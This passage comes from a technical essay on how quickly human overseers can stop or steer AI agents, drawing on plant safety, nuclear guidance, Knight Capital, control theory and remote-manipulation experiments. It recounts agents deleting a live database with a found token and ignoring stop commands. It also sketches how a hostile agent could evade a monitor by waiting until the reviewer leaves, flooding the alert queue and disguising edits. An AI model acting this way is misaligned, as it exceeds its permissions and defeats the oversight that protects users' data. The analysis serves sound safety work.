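They applied this minimum to a plant that separates xylene, a chemical made from oil. In one simulated failure, the gas leaving a compressor heated from the alarm setting of 80°C to the equipment's limit of 120°C. In others, the pressure in a column rose too high or the liquid at its base fell too low. All three went from the alarm setting to the limit in far less than 20 minutes, so Akintoye and Harrow concluded that an alarm with an operator would not protect effectively against any of them.

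The company has 80.8 minutes after the alert, so by this test it may rely on a person. But the guide's minimum is meant for a control room, where an operator can turn to an alarm when it sounds. The company's alert goes into a queue, and the reviewer finishes only 39% of cases within 30 minutes of the alert.

The alarm also has to reach the operator, whose speed otherwise makes no difference. Akintoye and Harrow recount that at the Buncefield oil depot in England, a tank's level sensor failed, so the operator got no high-level alarm. An independent switch that should have shut off the flow failed too, and the tank overflowed and exploded.

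### Why the average is not enough

An average total of 70.2 minutes appears to fit into 90. However, review times vary widely, and each case has its own. After detection and the final minute for the stop command, the queue and review can take at most 79.8 minutes. In the simple queue model, the chance that they take longer is:

```
  chance of missing the deadline  =  exp(−79.8 ÷ 60)  =  26%
```

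So the company would stop the agent too late in about one fault in four. If it wanted to miss the deadline in only 1% of faults, flagged cases would have to arrive at half the present rate:

| Flagged cases an hour | Mean time in queue and review | Chance of missing the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 120 minutes | 51% |
| 5 | 60 minutes | 26% |
| 4 | 30 minutes | 7% |
| 3 | 20 minutes | 2% |
| 2.5 | 17 minutes | 1% |

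Half of the stops that miss the deadline miss it by more than 42 minutes, by which time the fault has corrupted nearly 44,000 records. The average damage is also a poor guide, because with five cases arriving an hour it is infinite in this model. This happens because the damage grows faster than long waits become rare. The average is finite only when fewer than about 3.2 cases arrive an hour. In a real database, the number of records would limit the damage.

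These results depend on several assumptions, and some matter much more than others:

- The damage keeps doubling every 15 minutes. If it doubled every ten, the deadline would be 60 minutes and the chance of missing it 44%.
- Detection takes 9.2 minutes. If each action gave the monitor only a fifth as much evidence, detection would take 46 minutes and the chance would be 49%. Ordinary variation around 9.2 minutes hardly changes the result.
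- The company accepts 6,400 corrupted records. Accepting twice as many would add only 15 minutes and lower the chance to 21%.
- The fault sets off one alert, which joins the queue like any other case, and the reviewer is always on duty.
- The reviewer recognises the fault and the first stop command works.

The last two points mean that the true chance is probably higher than 26%.

Process engineers often leave a margin by requiring a response time of less than half the process safety time. The company fails this test because its response time of 61 minutes is 75% of the 80.8 minutes available. Dearden considers the 50% rule arbitrary because it doesn't account for how quickly each system slows with age. The rule is equivalent to letting the response time grow by 7% a year for ten years, which may be realistic for a valve in a dirty process but is excessive for clean electrical equipment.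 Dearden would instead estimate the growth for each part, check it in regular tests, and require the system to be fast enough even at the end of its working life.

The company's loop could slow down much sooner than a valve would. If flagged cases rose by just 5%, from five an hour to 5.25, the mean time in the queue and review would rise from 60 minutes to 80. That would use up the whole 19.8 minutes and raise the chance of missing the deadline to 37%. The company should therefore recalculate whenever the number of flagged cases changes, rather than once a year.

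### Time available and time required

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has faced the same question about nuclear plant operators. Some plants rely on operators to leave the control room during a fire and work valves or switches by hand. The NRC's 2007 report *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852) sets out how to judge whether the operators would have enough time.

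An action is feasible if operators can complete it within the available time, and one success in three attempts would be enough to show this. It is reliable if different crews can complete it repeatedly under varying conditions, with a high success rate. The company's loop meets the deadline for about three in four faults, so stopping the agent is feasible but not reliable.

The NRC includes diagnosing the problem, deciding, fetching equipment, travelling, carrying out the action, and checking that it worked in the time required. The company has no signal to confirm that the agent has stopped, so its one-minute figure leaves out the check. The guidance also calls for enough time for an operator to recover from an initial mistake. If the company reserved ten minutes for noticing a failed stop and trying again, the chance of missing the deadline would rise from 26% to 31%.

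The NRC asks for a margin because a demonstration leaves out factors that can affect the response to a real fire. Smoke, noise and stress may slow people down, instruments may fail, and crews differ. Variations in the fire can also shorten the available time, so the margin has to cover uncertainty in both the time needed and the time available. An exercise in which a rested reviewer stops a familiar fault would leave out similar factors.

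A margin in minutes is also hard to interpret unless the company knows how much its response time varies. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* describes a margin calculation based on the total time window, the delay until operators get a cue, their median response time, and the time to carry out the action. If the company subtracts 9.2 minutes for detection, the median 41.6 minutes for queue and review, and one minute for the stop from its 90-minute window, it gets a margin of 38 minutes. Yet the same loop misses the deadline in 26% of faults.

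### Knight Capital, where losses grew by the minute

On August 1, 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost control of the automated trading software that sent its orders to the stock market. The software was not an AI agent, but it worked much faster than the people overseeing it. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

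A technician at Knight had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. The old code still on that server kept sending orders to the market without registering that the market had already filled them. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost over $460 million.

Spread evenly over the 45 minutes, the loss was about $10 million a minute, so a firm willing to lose $50 million would have had roughly five minutes to stop the software. This estimate is rough because the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight got rid of the unwanted shares. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. The unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion in total, so at an even pace they would have passed $2 million in under a second.

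Knight's clearest chance to act came before the harm began. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the software and an error. The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had 89 minutes between the first email and the first bad trades. Nobody acted on the emails. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not usually read them.

Senior staff noticed the growing positions when the market opened, so detection was not the main delay after that. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not show the limits, and fell behind during heavy trading, making its reports inaccurate. Because the account held shares from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. The software kept trading while they searched for the cause. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working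 properly, which made those servers run the faulty code too.

The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A deadline can provide that guidance. If staff know they have five minutes, they can agree in advance to disconnect at four, whether or not anyone has found the cause.

### PocketOS, where no human could meet the deadline

In April 2026, a coding agent made by Cursor was doing a routine task in a test environment when it deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which provides software to car rental businesses. The deletion was widely reported to have taken nine seconds, a figure that *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) attributes to PocketOS's founder.

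According to Abdelwahab's report for Railway, the company that hosted the database, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found an access token on the user's computer and sent Railway a single delete command. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway's system carried out such commands immediately, with no way to undo them, although anyone who deleted the same data through the website had 48 hours to change their mind.

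The agent in the worked case would take three actions in nine seconds, but stopping it takes a minute. Even someone watching the PocketOS agent in real time would have had to notice the destructive command, understand that it affected the live database, and block it before it ran. Stopping the agent after the command arrived would not have saved the data, so faster review cannot solve this problem.

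Railway recovered the data, and its system now delays deletions by 48 hours for agents as well. The time available to stop a deletion has therefore gone from seconds to two days, although neither the agent nor its overseer has changed. Two days is ample for the company's reviewer, but only if somebody notices the deletion. OpenAI, for example, took at least a week to recognise that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

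PocketOS is one of 695 publicly reported incidents that Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. They sorted the incidents into 12 overlapping types of failure. In 60 incidents, people could see that something was wrong but had no meaningful chance to stop it before it took effect. In 54 of these, the AI system had high autonomy, meaning that it took the lead while people delegated, approved or observed.

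Wang and colleagues point out that a series of actions, unlike a single chatbot answer, could in principle leave time to intervene. In the incidents they examined, nobody intervened in time. Sometimes the agent was too fast, as at PocketOS, and sometimes nothing made it pause before an important step. Someone tricked a financial company's agent into exporting 45,000 customer records, and the system logged the export only after the data had left.

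In another 42 incidents, a stop or handover did not work. In probably the best-known case, a Meta employee watched an agent delete her email and sent it several stop commands from her phone, with no effect. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, she had permanently lost more than 200 emails. Her response time included getting to another device, which a company could easily leave out of its own estimate.

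These counts cannot show how often overseers run out of time. The incidents come from public databases of failures and controversies, and Wang and colleagues excluded cases in which no failure or harm occurred, so the collection leaves out agents that someone stopped before they did any damage. Wang and colleagues also warn against drawing conclusions from differences in the counts. The 54 out of 60 is therefore not evidence that autonomy makes timely intervention less likely, although it probably does.

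### Time limits in law

The US rule that the SEC found Knight had broken requires brokers to have controls that block orders above pre-set financial limits before those orders reach the market. It sets no deadline in minutes, and the speed of a human response hardly matters under such a rule because the software has to block the order first.

The EU does set a time limit for one part of the loop, the alert. Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which covers algorithmic trading, requires a firm's monitoring system to produce real-time alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $850,000 in that time. A firm could meet this limit and still take far too long to read the alert. The limit would also do little to help the company in the worked case, where most of the 9.2 minutes of detection is spent waiting for enough evidence to justify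 an alert.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for human overseers of high-risk AI systems to be able to interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state, but it sets no deadline for doing so. It also says that oversight should be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and its context of use. A company could use a deadline calculation to support a claim that its oversight is proportionate, but the article doesn't require one. A stop button that works an hour too late might therefore satisfy a literal reading of the interruption clause, though probably not the proportionality requirement.

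A single legal deadline for stopping all agents would make little sense, since the time available was seconds for the PocketOS database and is 90 minutes for the company's records. A law could instead require each company to state its own deadline and how often it expects to miss it.

### When nobody knows the available time

The 90-minute calculation needs a growth rate, but a company that has just deployed a new agent has no past faults to measure one from. The next fault may also spread differently from the last. Plant engineering offers a partial answer. When Akintoye and Harrow could not tell exactly when a vessel would burst, they used the earlier point at which it would reach its design limit.

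For an agent, the equivalent is the most damage that its permissions allow. The company may not know how a faulty agent will behave, but it can find out how many records one edit is able to change. At 20 edits a minute, this gives a worst-case deadline, and the chance of missing it follows from the same detection, review and stopping times as before:

| Most records one edit can change | Time to corrupt 6,400 records | Chance of missing the deadline |
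|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 0.6% |
| 10 | 32 minutes | 70% |
| 100 | 3.2 minutes | Almost certain |
| 6,400 or more | One edit | Certain |

The table assumes that the agent cannot make more than 20 edits a minute, start copies of itself, or cause another program to spread the damage. The company has to check each of these assumptions, because if any is wrong, the damage could exceed the worst-case estimate.

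An agent that deliberately works against its overseer is harder to stop in time, because it might choose when to act. The 26% chance of missing the deadline is an average over faults that start at random times, but an agent that understood the company's routine could wait until the reviewer went home. It could also first set off ten harmless alerts to fill the queue, which would raise that chance to about 82% even if the queue were otherwise empty. If it made its harmful edits look ordinary, the monitor would take longer to flag them.

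It is uncertain whether a given agent would do this. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain that continuing to operate or gaining more freedom of action could help a system complete its task, depending on its objective and environment, but that a capable AI will not necessarily seek power or resist intervention. The company can calculate the deadline without settling this question by assuming that the fault begins at the worst possible time, with the reviewer absent, the queue full and the agent using every permission it has.

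The objection to worst-case estimates is that a company that followed them everywhere would block or interrupt a great deal of useful work. Almost any agent with permission to delete a database has a worst-case deadline of a few seconds, including many that will never delete anything by mistake. The engineers at the UK steam plant accepted a five-minute wait to avoid unnecessary shutdowns.

It seems sensible to assume the worst case for irreversible actions, since one mistake can exceed any limit on damage. For damage that the company can repair, a measured growth rate is good enough if the company has seen several faults and allows for one that spreads faster than those. Until it has those measurements, it should use the deadline implied by the agent's permissions.

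## Calculating the delay at which correction becomes unstable

The company's loop stops the agent before the 90-minute deadline in about three faults out of four. A stop is a single command that only has to arrive in time. But an overseer may prefer to keep a useful agent running and steer it by making small changes to its rules, reading the next reports and adjusting again. Delay limits steering differently, because a correction based on an old report can make the present error worse, so the next correction has to fix a larger error.

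### A shower with a long pipe

The person in the shower, who keeps turning the tap while the hot water is still in the pipes, ends up swinging between too hot and too cold. Plus' *shower equation*, an article from an online mathematics magazine, explains that an equation describes this and many other delayed effects, from climate change to COVID-19. A simple version is:

```
  dx/dt  =  −k × x(t − T)
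```

Here, x is the error, T is the loop delay, and k is the strength of the correction. The rate at which the error changes depends on what the error was a time T earlier.

The same equation can describe an overseer. Suppose they want an agent to ask for approval before 30% of its edits, but it asks before 40%, an error of 10 percentage points. With k = 2 per hour, the overseer at first loosens the rules fast enough to bring that share down by 20 points an hour. With no delay, they would ease off as the error shrank, and the error would fall by 63% every half hour.

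Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, sets out what happens when there is a delay. Only the product kT matters:

| Loop delay, if k = 2 per hour | kT | What the error does |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 11 minutes | Up to 1/e, or 0.37 | Shrinks without overshooting |
| 11 to 47 minutes | 0.37 to 1.57 | Overshoots, but by less each time |
| 47 minutes | π/2, or 1.57 | Keeps swinging by the same amount |
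| Over 47 minutes | Over 1.57 | Swings further each time |

At the 47-minute limit, the error takes four times the delay to swing up and down once, so every correction comes a quarter of a cycle late. When the error passes through zero, the overseer is still responding to its last peak. They therefore correct hardest when no correction is needed, which pushes the error past zero.

With a delay of 30 minutes, each overshoot is about half the size of the one before. With the 70-minute delay in the worked case, each is about 1.7 times the size of the one before. An agent that asked for approval 10 points too often would later ask 17 points too rarely, then 28 points too often, with about two hours between one extreme and the next. For these swings to die away, an overseer with that delay would have to correct more gently, keeping k below 1.35 per hour. Preventing the swings would require k below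 about 0.32 per hour.

These limits assume that every correction responds to information of the same age. Haskovec also considers a controller that responds to a mix of newer and older information. If the ages follow an exponential distribution, the average age must be at most 1/4 ÷ k, or 7.5 minutes here, to prevent overshooting. But the swings always die away in this model, however high the average age, because some of the information is always fresh. This result doesn't apply to a reviewer who takes reports one at a time from a long queue, because that reviewer gets no fresh information.

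The limit is different for regular snapshots. If the overseer works from the latest snapshot and has no other delay, the loop is stable as long as k times the interval between snapshots is below 2, according to *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* (2016). With k = 2 per hour, the snapshots must be less than an hour apart.

The same paper gives an example where extra help makes a stable loop unstable. Suppose an overseer reads a snapshot every hour and spends the hour making a correction 1.8 times the size of the error. An error of 10 becomes −8, then 6.4, and keeps shrinking towards zero. Now suppose a colleague fixes the error just after each snapshot. The overseer doesn't know this and still makes the full correction, so the error goes from 10 to −18, then to about 32, even though both people start by pushing in the right direction.

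### Phase margin and crossover frequency

Most loops have more parts than the shower. The overseer may average several reports before acting, for example, or the agent may take a while to settle into new rules. Control engineers have a general formula for the extra delay that a stable loop can take, which *Stability Margins of L1 Adaptive Controller* applies to a controller that adapts as it runs:

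```
  delay margin  =  phase margin (in radians) ÷ crossover frequency
```

The crossover frequency is the frequency at which a regular swing in the error comes back the same size after one trip around the loop. Slower swings come back larger, because corrections have time to build up, and faster ones come back smaller.

The swing also comes back late. If it is half a cycle late at the crossover frequency, the correction reinforces the error it should oppose, and the swing sustains itself. The phase margin is how much later the swing could be before reaching that point, measured as an angle (a full cycle is 2π radians, or 360°). An extra delay makes the swing later by the delay times the frequency, so the delay margin is the phase margin divided by the frequency. If there are several crossover frequencies, the delay margin is the smallest result.

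For the simple loop with no delay yet, the crossover frequency is k and the phase margin is π/2, which gives the same 47 minutes as before. Now suppose that the overseer responds to a running average that takes about half an hour to catch up with a change. The averaging shrinks fast swings and makes them later:

```
  crossover frequency ω:   2 ÷ (ω × √(1 + 0.25ω²))  =  1
                           ω  =  1.57 radians per hour

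  phase margin             =  π − 1.57 − 0.67  =  0.90 radians, or 52°

  delay margin             =  0.90 ÷ 1.57  =  0.58 hours, or about 35 minutes
```

In the second line, 1.57 radians is the lateness from corrections building up (the crossover frequency is also 1.57 by coincidence), and 0.67 is the lateness from averaging. The half-hour average shortens the original 47-minute limit by only about 12 minutes because it also weakens the overseer's response to fast swings.

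A loop just inside its delay margin still oscillates for a long time after each disturbance. Amplifier designers usually keep a phase margin of at least 45° for this reason. The same standard would cut the longest tolerable delay for the simple loop from 47 minutes to 24.

### Faults that grow by themselves

If nobody touches the tap, the shower stays at the wrong temperature but gets no worse. The corrupted records in the worked case double every 15 minutes, so the equation needs a growth term:

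```
  dx/dt  =  a × x(t)  −  k × x(t − T)
```

As before, the growth rate a is 0.046 per minute. Suppose the company left the agent running while the reviewer restored records from a backup, at a rate proportional to the last reported count. If k were below a, the damage would outgrow the repairs. If k were too high, the reviewer would restore more than necessary and overwrite good edits. The range between these two limits narrows as the delay gets longer:

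| Loop delay | Values of k that work |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1 to 6.2 times the growth rate |
| 10 minutes | 1 to 2.8 times |
| 15 minutes | 1 to 1.7 times |
| 20 minutes | 1 to 1.1 times |
| 21.6 minutes or more | None |

The range disappears when aT reaches 1, at a delay of 21.6 minutes in the worked case. *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (2025) proves that beyond this point no correction proportional to the last observed error can work, whatever its strength. For such a correction to work, the fault must grow by less than a factor of *e*, about 2.7, during one loop delay.

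The company's loop takes 70 minutes, and the damage grows about 25-fold in that time. A repair sized for 100 corrupted records would take effect when there were about 2,500. The company therefore can't bring this fault under control with repairs, but it can often stop the agent in time. A stop command doesn't have to match the amount of damage, and it ends the growth rather than having to outpace it.

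Steering might be possible if follow-up reports skipped the queue. The loop would then take 11 minutes, ten for the review and one for the response to work, and it would be stable for any k between 1 and about 2.5 times the growth rate. But one slow review could take the loop past the limit.

### The best that a fixed rule can do

A reviewer who also considered the trend in the damage might tolerate more delay than one who used only the latest count. In *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, Middleton and Miller (2007) found a limit on how much such improvements can achieve with any linear time-invariant controller. This kind of controller can use the whole history of measurements and of its own actions, but doubling the measurements must double its response, and its rule can't change over time.

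If the process has one part that grows steadily at rate a, no such controller has a delay margin above 2/a. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) restates this bound and gives a general formula that also covers growing oscillations. In the worked case, 2/a is 43.3 minutes, during which the damage grows about 7.4-fold. This limit is twice the one for simple proportional correction but still far short of 70 minutes.

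Before relying on this figure, the company should check whether its situation meets the conditions:

- **One growing part.** The worked case assumes a single fault with a constant doubling time. If corrupted records also set off a second fault that grew separately, the true limit could be lower.
- **No wrong-way response.** Some corrections make things worse before they make them better. A restore, for instance, might briefly break the links between records. If this effect has a time constant of five minutes, the bound falls by ten minutes, to about 33.
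- **A rule that stays the same.** Middleton and Miller cite earlier proofs that a controller whose rule varies over time can have a delay margin as large as its designer likes. A person who changes tactics after an overshoot is not a time-invariant controller.
- **An unknown delay.** The controller has to work at every delay from zero up to the limit. The bound does not rule out a controller designed for a delay of exactly 70 minutes.

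The last two conditions mean that 43.3 minutes is not an absolute limit on what an overseer could do, but it is probably too long in practice. Middleton and Miller show that controllers can get as close to the bound as desired if there is only one growing part and no wrong-way response, but they warn that these are not practical designs. In their worked example, the controllers with nearly the longest delay margins had very poor gain margins, so a small misjudgement of how strongly the process responds could make the loop unstable. An overseer will rarely know the strength of an agent's response to a new instruction that precisely.

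Middleton and Miller also prove that there is no such bound for a process that merely accumulates errors, like the shower, where the controller can handle any delay if it corrects gently enough. A company choosing which tasks to steer should therefore first find out whether errors in each task grow if nobody intervenes.

### Predicting the present from an old report

If the overseer knows how long the delay is, they can correct the error they expect instead of the error in the report. They need a model of the fault and a list of the corrections they have already sent:

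```
  expected error  =  last reported error × exp(a × T)
                     −  effect of corrections already sent
```

The second line prevents the mistake in the shower of forgetting the hot water already on its way. In principle, this method removes the delay from the problem. *Finite-dimensional predictor-based feedback stabilization of a 1D linear reaction-diffusion equation* (2015) uses it to control a quantity that spreads and grows, such as heat in a rod with a reaction inside. The controller does nothing until the delay has passed once. It then combines the current measurement with its own recent actions, which turns the unstable part of the system into an ordinary control problem without delay. The proof holds for a constant delay of any length, as long as the delay is known.

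In any prediction from an old count, an error in the count grows along with the fault, here about 25-fold in 70 minutes. An error in the growth rate also matters. If the damage doubles every 14 minutes instead of 15, 100 corrupted records become 3,200, when the reviewer expected about 2,540. The reviewer then bases the correction on the wrong number and must wait more than an hour for a report that shows its effect.

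A predictor can also fail when the delay is shorter than expected. A predictor with a fixed model is a linear time-invariant controller, so the 2007 bound applies to it. If it works at 70 minutes, it must fail at some delay of 43.3 minutes or less, because it corrects for growth that has not happened yet. This would be a serious problem in the worked case, where half of the cases clear the queue and review in under 42 minutes. To avoid this, the reviewer would have to use the actual age of each report, which requires a timestamp on every report and every correction.

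The best-known predictor is the Smith predictor, which the engineer Otto Smith invented in 1957. It runs a model of the process that leaves out the delay and responds to the model's output immediately. It also runs a delayed copy of the model, compares that copy's output with the real measurements, and adds the difference to the first model's output. This works well for many stable industrial processes, where a small difference between the model and reality fades by itself.

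The original Smith predictor fails on an unstable process even when its model is perfect. Suppose a disturbance adds ten corrupted records that the model doesn't contain. The controller sends each correction to both the process and the model, which changes both equally and so can't reduce the gap between them. The gap doubles every 15 minutes and reaches 2,560 records after two hours. Later predictors avoid this by restarting each prediction from the newest measurement, so an error can grow for only one loop delay. An overseer who keeps a running estimate of the damage should likewise replace that estimate with the latest count instead of adjusting it.

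### When the delay varies

The calculations so far mostly assume a constant delay, but the time a report spends in a queue varies. Delays also vary in control loops whose signals travel over shared computer networks. Researchers in networked control study these loops and look for a maximum allowable delay, below which the delay can vary in any way without making the loop unstable.

A common method uses a Lyapunov–Krasovskii functional, a single number that measures how far the loop is from where it should be. It resembles the energy of a swinging pendulum. If the number always falls, the swings must die away. The researcher proceeds in four steps:

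1. Build the number from the square of the current error, plus a weighted total of how much the error has changed during the last T minutes. The recent past has to count, because corrections based on it are still on their way.
2. Use the loop's equation to work out how quickly the number changes. Wherever the answer depends on the exact delay, substitute the worst case.
3. Search for weights that make the number fall at all times. If the search finds them, the loop is stable for every delay up to T.
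4. Increase T and repeat until the search fails.

For the simple loop with k = 2 per hour, the most basic version of this method proves stability for delays up to 30 minutes (kT = 1). The true limit for a delay that varies in any way is 45 minutes (kT = 1.5), so this version's limit is a third too low.

These results are cautious mainly because of the second and third steps. The substitution allows for combinations of unfavorable conditions that can't all happen together, and the search for this kind of number can fail even when the loop is stable. More elaborate versions get closer to the true limit but need more computation. Even the true limit may be cautious in practice, because it covers patterns of delay that may never occur.

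Ringh and colleagues show how much the result can depend on the method. They used a different test, for constant delays, on a system whose theoretical upper limit was about 18.3 time units. By changing one number in the test and leaving the system the same, they raised the delay for which they could guarantee stability close to that limit. A company that calculates a low maximum allowable delay should therefore try a better test before paying for a faster loop.

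The company cannot use any method of this kind to approve its present queue, because the queue has no maximum delay. The company would first have to set one, for example by pausing the agent whenever the newest report was older than a fixed limit.

### Whether the mathematics applies to language-model agents

An obvious objection is that an AI agent built on a language model is not a linear system. Telling it twice to be careful does not make it twice as careful. A permission is either on or off, and one word in an instruction can change the agent's behaviour completely. The objection is correct, and it rules out these calculations for many kinds of oversight. They can still be useful as an approximation if the company can measure the following:

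- the error, as a number that it records repeatedly, such as how far the share of edits sent for approval is from the target;
- how much that number moves after a correction of a given size;
- what the number does if nobody intervenes;
- the delay before each report arrives and before each correction takes effect.

The response also has to be roughly proportional and consistent. Doubling a correction should roughly double its effect, and the same correction should work about as well next week. A numerical setting, such as the risk score above which the agent must ask for approval, might meet these conditions over a limited range, but an instruction in ordinary language probably won't. If the company replaces the model behind its agent, it has to measure everything again.

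A linear model can correctly predict the start of instability and still be wrong about what happens next. In the simple equation the swings grow forever, but the share of edits sent for approval can't go below 0% or above 100%. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) studies a regulator that punishes misbehaviour based on old information. Near its balance point, the model becomes unstable at the same π/2 limit as the shower, but beyond that limit the swings settle at a fixed size. A company could still find them unacceptable if its agents alternated between recklessness and refusing ordinary work.

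Itkin then simulated 240 agents and varied how they made decisions. Agents with a fixed policy never went into large swings, whatever the delay. Agents that reacted immediately to the current level of enforcement were stable without delay, but 96% of their runs went into large swings once the delay reached eight steps. For agents that learned from past punishments, the figure was 66% with a delay of 20 steps, although many of their runs were unstable even with no delay. The agents were much simpler than language models, but the result suggests that an overseer should find out whether an agent adapts to the oversight, because k and a may not stay constant if it does.

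Several works from 2026 describe language-model systems as control loops. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) treats the software around a model as the controller and defines "control lag" as the number of steps from the detection of an anomaly until a correction reaches the model. This lag is close to the later part of the loop delay, but the paper calls a system stable if its expected progress towards a goal does not decline, so the limits in this section don't directly apply. *When control meets large language models* (2026) surveys research that represents a language model as a set of internal states that change over time and connects the model to an outside controller that monitors and corrects its output.

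Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, come closer to a calculation. They treat a model's response time as a delay, a failed call as a lost message, and a hallucination as a bounded disturbance, and they suggest Lyapunov–Krasovskii methods for analysing the delay. But in their setup the language model is the slow supervisor, and a fast conventional controller below it keeps a physical machine stable. An overseer of an AI agent usually has no such controller. Du and Chan also call their stability argument a design template, not a theorem, and say the field's main open problem is that formal stability proofs are widely lacking.

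The closest match to delayed oversight is a study of groups of language models that debate a claim while a verifier corrects them. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, calculates how much of the error a verifier can correct in each round if its information is several rounds old. When the agents have little other influence pulling them towards the truth, the limit is:

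```
  largest stable share per round  =  2 × sin(π ÷ (4d + 2)),   d = delay in rounds
```

This gives 100% for a delay of one round, 62% for two, and 45% for three. A verifier that corrected half of the reported error each round would be stable with a two-round delay and unstable with a three-round delay. The formula also applies to an overseer who makes one correction after each batch of reports, as long as the other conditions hold.

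The experiments with real language models only weakly support the equation. In debates about numerical estimates, errors varied more when the delay was longer in five of the six models. But an outside program used the delayed rule to calculate the corrections, so the result shows mainly that the models passed on a delayed signal. In a separate study of 400 factual questions, the models often declined to answer, and Itkin could not tell whether delay made the errors swing more or less. He concludes that a real language-model loop must be measured itself and can't be assumed to follow the equation.

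A company can check its logs for oscillation caused by delay without assuming a linear model. Near the stability limit, the simple loop oscillates with a period of about four times the delay. In Itkin's computer simulation of a verifier whose corrections were capped in size, the cycle lasted 9.4 rounds with a delay of two rounds, close to the 9.7 predicted by the linear formula. If a company's loop takes 70 minutes and its rules go from too strict to too loose and back about every four or five hours, delay is a likely cause. A daily cycle would more likely come from working hours or the pattern of incoming work.

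## Testing the limit by experiment

The stability formulas need figures that few companies have, such as how strongly an agent responds to a correction. A company without a trusted model of its oversight loop can add delay to the loop and record how long the delay is when the overseer starts to fail. Engineers have run such experiments since the 1960s, mostly on people controlling distant machines.

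### Moving and then waiting

Space exploration prompted some of this work, because a signal relayed by satellite takes five or six seconds to reach the Moon and return. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, timed people on a simple handling task. They found that, in some circumstances, they could use trials without delay to predict how long the task would take with it. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, reported that most operators, without being told to, made a movement, stopped until the delayed picture caught up, and then moved again, a strategy he called "move-and-wait".

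Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, tested the strategy on a mechanical arm that copied the movements of the operator's own arm. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and fitted a plate over a peg, while watching a television picture that ran 3.5 seconds late. They managed all three tasks but took about ten times as long as without the delay. The time rose in proportion to the number of waits, and each wait cost slightly more than one delay. As an approximation:

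```
  time with delay  ≈  time without delay  +  number of waits × delay
```

Suppose an overseer needs five corrections to get an agent's rules right, and would finish in 20 minutes if each correction showed its effect at once. With the worked case's 70-minute loop delay, the job takes 370 minutes, or just over six hours. If the company wants it done within an eight-hour day, the longest tolerable delay is (480 − 20) ÷ 5, or 92 minutes.

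Delay did the most harm to precise work. In the plate task, the size of the hole made no clear difference without delay, but with delay the tighter fit took significantly longer. A trial without delay can therefore miss the part of a job that delay will make hard. Without delay, Black's participants also found the right position by moving the object quickly back and forth around it, but with delay they could no longer do this. Similarly, an overseer who likes to try several settings in quick succession could not do so if each result took an hour to arrive.

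Waiting was safe in these experiments because a wooden block stays where it is. In the worked case, the damage grows about 25-fold during one 70-minute wait, so move-and-wait would be a very poor way to repair the records. It suits errors that don't grow during the wait, such as an approval rule that is somewhat too strict.

A moving car is closer to the case of the corrupted records. Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024) study remote driving and add an "act-and-wait" strategy to the remote operator's control to keep the vehicle stable. In general, such a controller acts briefly, then waits for the effects of its action to appear. They also note that communication delays change with location, network congestion and weather, and that reaction times differ between operators. Black's video tape always produced a delay of exactly 3.5 seconds, so his results don't show the effect of a varying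 delay.

### Raising the difficulty until control fails

An experimenter can also keep the delay fixed and make the task harder. In *A "Critical" Tracking Task for Manual Control Research*, Jex, McDonnell and Phatak (1966) asked people to steady something that drifted away from its target, and made it drift faster and faster until they lost control. This is like balancing a stick that keeps getting shorter, since shorter sticks fall faster. The drift speed at which people lost control depended mainly on their effective delay, which covers the time to perceive the error, react and move.

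A model by the engineer Duane McRuer helps to explain why one number can describe so much. People adapt to the machine they are controlling. In the range of frequencies that matters most for stability, the person and machine together behave roughly like the shower in the previous section, with one correction strength and one delay. For errors that grow by themselves, the limit given there (growth rate × delay = 1) means that:

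```
  effective delay  ≈  1 ÷ growth rate at which control fails
```

Someone who lost control when the error was growing at a rate of five per second would have an effective delay of about a fifth of a second.

The company could use the same test on a simulated fault. Suppose the reviewer restores records while the damage spreads, and follow-up reports skip the queue, giving a calculated loop delay of 11 minutes. The simulation shortens the doubling time in steps, and the reviewer loses control when the damage doubles every ten minutes. The growth rate is then 0.069 per minute, and the effective delay is 14.4 minutes. The extra 3.4 minutes might come from hesitation, or from checking whether the last correction worked. In the original fault, this extra delay would lower the strongest safe correction from about 2.5 times the growth rate to 1.8 times.

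The result depends on the reviewer's skill as well as the delay. A reviewer who anticipates the trend can keep control for longer than one who responds only to the latest count, and so will appear to have a shorter delay. The test is also slow. Nobody can tell whether the damage is under control until several corrections have taken effect, so each level of difficulty would have to last at least an hour.

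### How many agents one person can supervise

When one person oversees several agents, each one waits while the person attends to the others. Researchers have tried to calculate how many robots one person can manage. They start from neglect tolerance, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an accepted level. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use this time as the measure of a robot's autonomy.

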